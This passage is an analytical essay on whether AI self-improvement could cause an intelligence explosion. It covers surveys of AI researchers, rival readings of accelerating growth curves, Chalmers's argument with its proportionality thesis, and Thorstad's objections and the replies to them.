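Progress in many small steps gives more warning than progress in a few large ones, because chance has less effect on the average of many waiting times. With doublings, the observer needs nine exact dates. METR's record from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 covers only six and a half doublings, each with a wide margin of error. (The comparison is loose, since the time horizon is not the quantity in the model.)

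Real observers need more data than the ideal one. Li and colleagues suggest, without a full proof, that someone who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements as the ideal observer. For steps of 5 per cent, that means around 71 improvements, which take 12.5 months. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Li and colleagues leave for future work the more realistic case in which acceleration begins at an unknown time partway through the record.

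Nobody has a complete list of improvements with their dates, either. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts, all produced by an AI system, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

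## What experts expect and why they disagree about a discontinuity

National statistics and tests of AI can't yet show whether AI will speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion, so forecasters also ask people who work in the field. Researchers know things that aren't in the data, such as how often promising methods fail, but their expertise doesn't make them good at predicting the field's progress.

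### Asking researchers about an explosion

Most surveys of AI researchers focus on when machines will match people, but since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has also asked what will happen next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's third survey. In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year responded.

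Respondents imagined that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 300 of them then read a short argument that technology, including AI itself, will advance faster if AI systems do nearly all research and development, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Other questions covered the state of the world 2 and 30 years after such machines arrive.

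| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical respondent thus expects technology to speed up dramatically at some point, but probably not at once. However, researchers are deeply split, which the medians don't show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 12 per cent of researchers called the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent, the largest group, quite unlikely.

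Another result from 2023 fits badly with an even chance of an intelligence explosion. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if each input, taken separately, had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If researchers matter that little, adding millions of artificial ones to a fixed stock of computers should help less than the argument supposes. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0 or 100 per cent.

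### What the answers are worth

Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part. If half of those who replied think an intelligence explosion is at least as likely as not, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent, depending on what the other 85 per cent believe. Those extremes are very unlikely, but a large sample does not help rule them out. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in the field, 29 of whom answered. The letter warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered.

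The wording of a question matters at least as much. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task* better than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the 50 per cent point was 2116. They also found that people who named a year for a given probability put the 50 per cent point for tasks 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. They cite a more extreme case from Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

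The explosion question includes an argument for an explosion but none against, which may have pushed the answers up. Its threshold, a tenfold speed-up, is also fairly modest. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, ever faster, until its abilities grow "beyond our comprehension". A researcher could expect the speed-up but reject an explosion in this stronger sense, so answers to the two questions shouldn't be averaged together.

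Past forecasts have a poor record, with some too early and others too late. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and AI has a long history of such disappointments. More recently, researchers have tended to be too cautious. Their date for machines that can do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the single year around the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 they expected to wait 22 years for AI that could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI released its 722 AI-written manuscripts. Mathematicians will need time to judge them, but 22 years already looks much too long.

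The answers about an explosion, by contrast, barely changed in seven years. They are conditional on the machines existing, so they did not have to change when the predicted dates did. Researchers may also have seen nothing in that time that bore on the question. They have never watched an explosion happen or fail to happen, so nobody can check whether their answers are too high or too low. The surveys are therefore very weak evidence for any particular probability, though they are good evidence that the idea is not fringe among AI researchers.

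### What people see in a rising curve

Experts who accept the same data also disagree about what kind of event lies ahead, if any. Sam Altman gave perhaps the calmest account in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which says that the takeoff has already started and that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". He expected people to be amazed by each new ability and soon take it for granted. Kurzweil holds a similar view. The best argument for it is that an exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly changes character. But that was equally true in 1900, so on this view "singularity" doesn't refer to any event. Altman also runs a company that benefits if the public finds the change gentle.

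Vinge places the discontinuity in what we can know about the future, because once minds greater than ours arrive, the growth curve depends on what they choose to do. The growth rate itself might not change.

Hanson expects a new growth mode, and his best argument is the precedent of farming and industry. Johansen and Sornette also expect a new regime, but they infer it from the infinite value in their fitted formula, which is a weaker reason. Modis thinks the steepest part of the curve is already behind us or very close. He can point out that world population has already stopped following its hyperbolic curve.

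Good predicted a runaway process from a cause, without any curve.

| What the steep part is | What follows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a smooth curve | More of the same | A sudden break that most people notice |
| The edge of what we can predict | Unknown | Human forecasts that stay accurate after superhuman AI arrives |
| A change of regime | Steady growth at a much higher rate | A growth rate that never settles |
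| A turning point | Slower growth | Growth that keeps speeding up for decades |
| A runaway process | Growth until something stops it | AI that does all the research without speeding it up |

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument in 2010. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

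1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much less specific than any of the dated forecasts. In 2010, Chalmers thought that human-level AI within thirty years would be surprising. He distrusted extrapolations from hardware because he saw software as the bottleneck.

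He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Someone could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or that the mind is not a mechanical system.

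The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of sexual reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but doesn't create greater intelligence when people get better at sex. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it cleverer either. Engineers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or letting it learn for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

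The third premise is Good's feedback loop. For the loop to keep going, an increase in intelligence must always bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations. If the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total increase never exceeds about 21 per cent. If the gain shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10 per cent, intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes some 10^20 generations.

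Chalmers thinks proportionality is plausible because small differences between designers can produce large differences in what they design. He writes that Alan Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing of importance. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single thing called intelligence. A self-improving ability, such as programming, would be enough if improving it also improved other abilities we care about. But a system could become an excellent programmer without getting better at other tasks, such as settling wars.

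Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivational, meaning that people, or the machines, decide not to continue. His article drw 26 commentaries, and in his reply he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

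He gives five reasons for doubt. A claim this extraordinary requires extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find; a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Some physical limits are close, since transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

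He adds that the example of Turing is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality holds through dozens of generations. Relying on it also confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without inventing anything like the computer. Both points seem right, and they leave the third premise with very little direct support.

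Thorstad's positive case is weaker. A bottleneck doesn't have to prevent dramatic change. In the earlier example, where people still had to do one step in ten, research could become almost ten times faster, which is close to the threshold in the AI Impacts question. The fact that ideas get harder to find isn't decisive either, as long as the returns ratio r is above 1.

In *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that answers the critics, Davidson and his co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of dangerous progress credible. Thorstad could accept much of this, since he argues against sustained growth by orders of magnitude.

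They also defend strong growth. A reader of the post objected to one of their assumptions, arguing that a thousand copies of one AI are worth less than a thousand different people because the copies share the same blind spots. Davidson's co-author replied that a company which could duplicate its best engineer would not have to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company full of them to suffer from groupthink. Groupthink would lower λ in the growth equation, and therefore r. The reader also caught a misprint in their evidence on linear programming, a standard optimisation problem. The corrected 90 per cent interval for r runs from 0.82 to 2.42 and, like the estimates described earlier, includes values on both sides of 1.

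### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute turns on which quantity is supposed to grow. Thorstad's clearest target is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth of intelligence equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom supposes that effort rises with the machine's intelligence and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. (These figures match Moravec's equation dV/dt = V + V².)

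Bostrom used Moore's law to defend his assumption that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad replies that each doubling of transistors eventually took eighteen times as much research as it once had. This refutes the assumption of constant effort, but each added transistor still took far less research than before. If intelligence rose in step with transistors, the feedback exponent would drop only from 1 to about 0.8, and intelligence in the model would still reach infinity.

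Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his fifth reason, that intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of transistors. If it did, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are a logarithmic scale, on which every 120 points double a player's odds against a fixed opponent, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes the general point about scales to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who used it against the singularity, but it applies equally to arguments for the singularity. Nobody has shown which scale measures the ability that matters here, designing the next system.

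Experts also disagree about how to extend trends whose cause nobody knows. Kurzweil and Modis both extend a fitted curve but reach opposite conclusions. The history of Moore's law suggests that a trend is safest to extend when someone knows what maintains it and can check that whatever maintains it will last. A fitted curve therefore needs a mechanism. Good and Chalmers propose a mechanism but have no measurement of its strength, so their argument needs a number like r.

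The two sides also disagree about the limits on machine intelligence. Chalmers sees no reason why evolution should have stopped close to the highest possible intelligence, while Thorstad points to overheating chips and factories that cost billions. Both can be right, because intelligence is not bound by the limits of silicon, though finding a way around those limits could take decades. If machines levelled off at ten times human ability, there would be no singularity in Thorstad's sense, but such machines would still be a serious concern.

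### One forecast, several verdicts

"Discontinuity" can mean an infinite value, a jump or merely very fast change. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time, and a weak one as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence. The paper argues for the strong definition because anything that reaches infinity has passed every lower threshold, so there is no need to debate where to put the threshold. However, no real machine could meet that definition. Chalmers says a singularity may or may not involve infinity, and mentions a looser use of the word for any rapid change with unpredictable results.

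Suppose everyone agrees that technological progress will speed up smoothly until it is ten times as fast after five years, roughly as in the AI Impacts question.

| Year | Speed at the end of the year (today = 1) | Progress during the year, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.0 |

Nothing becomes infinite, so there is no discontinuity in the strict sense. Altman could say that there is no jump either, because progress is about 58 per cent faster at the end of each year than at the start, and no single month stands out. Hanson could answer that the world gets almost twenty years of progress in five, which would look like a vertical step on a chart covering ten thousand years. They would agree on every number in the table, but whether the curve contains a jump depends on the timescale that matters to the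 person asking. Five years is a short time for a school system or a legislature but a long time for a software company.

They would disagree about the sixth year. Kurzweil's smooth trend would take the speed to about 16 by the end of that year. Hanson's new mode might hold it at 10, Modis would expect it to fall, and a runaway process would push it above 16. All four curves can pass through the same five points, so more precise measurements of those years would not show which one is right. Knowing what caused the speed-up would help more. If companies had achieved it by buying ten times as many computers, it would fade when the money ran out. If AI systems were doing the research, and each improvement helped them by more than enough to offset the difficulty of making the next, it would continue until they met a limit.
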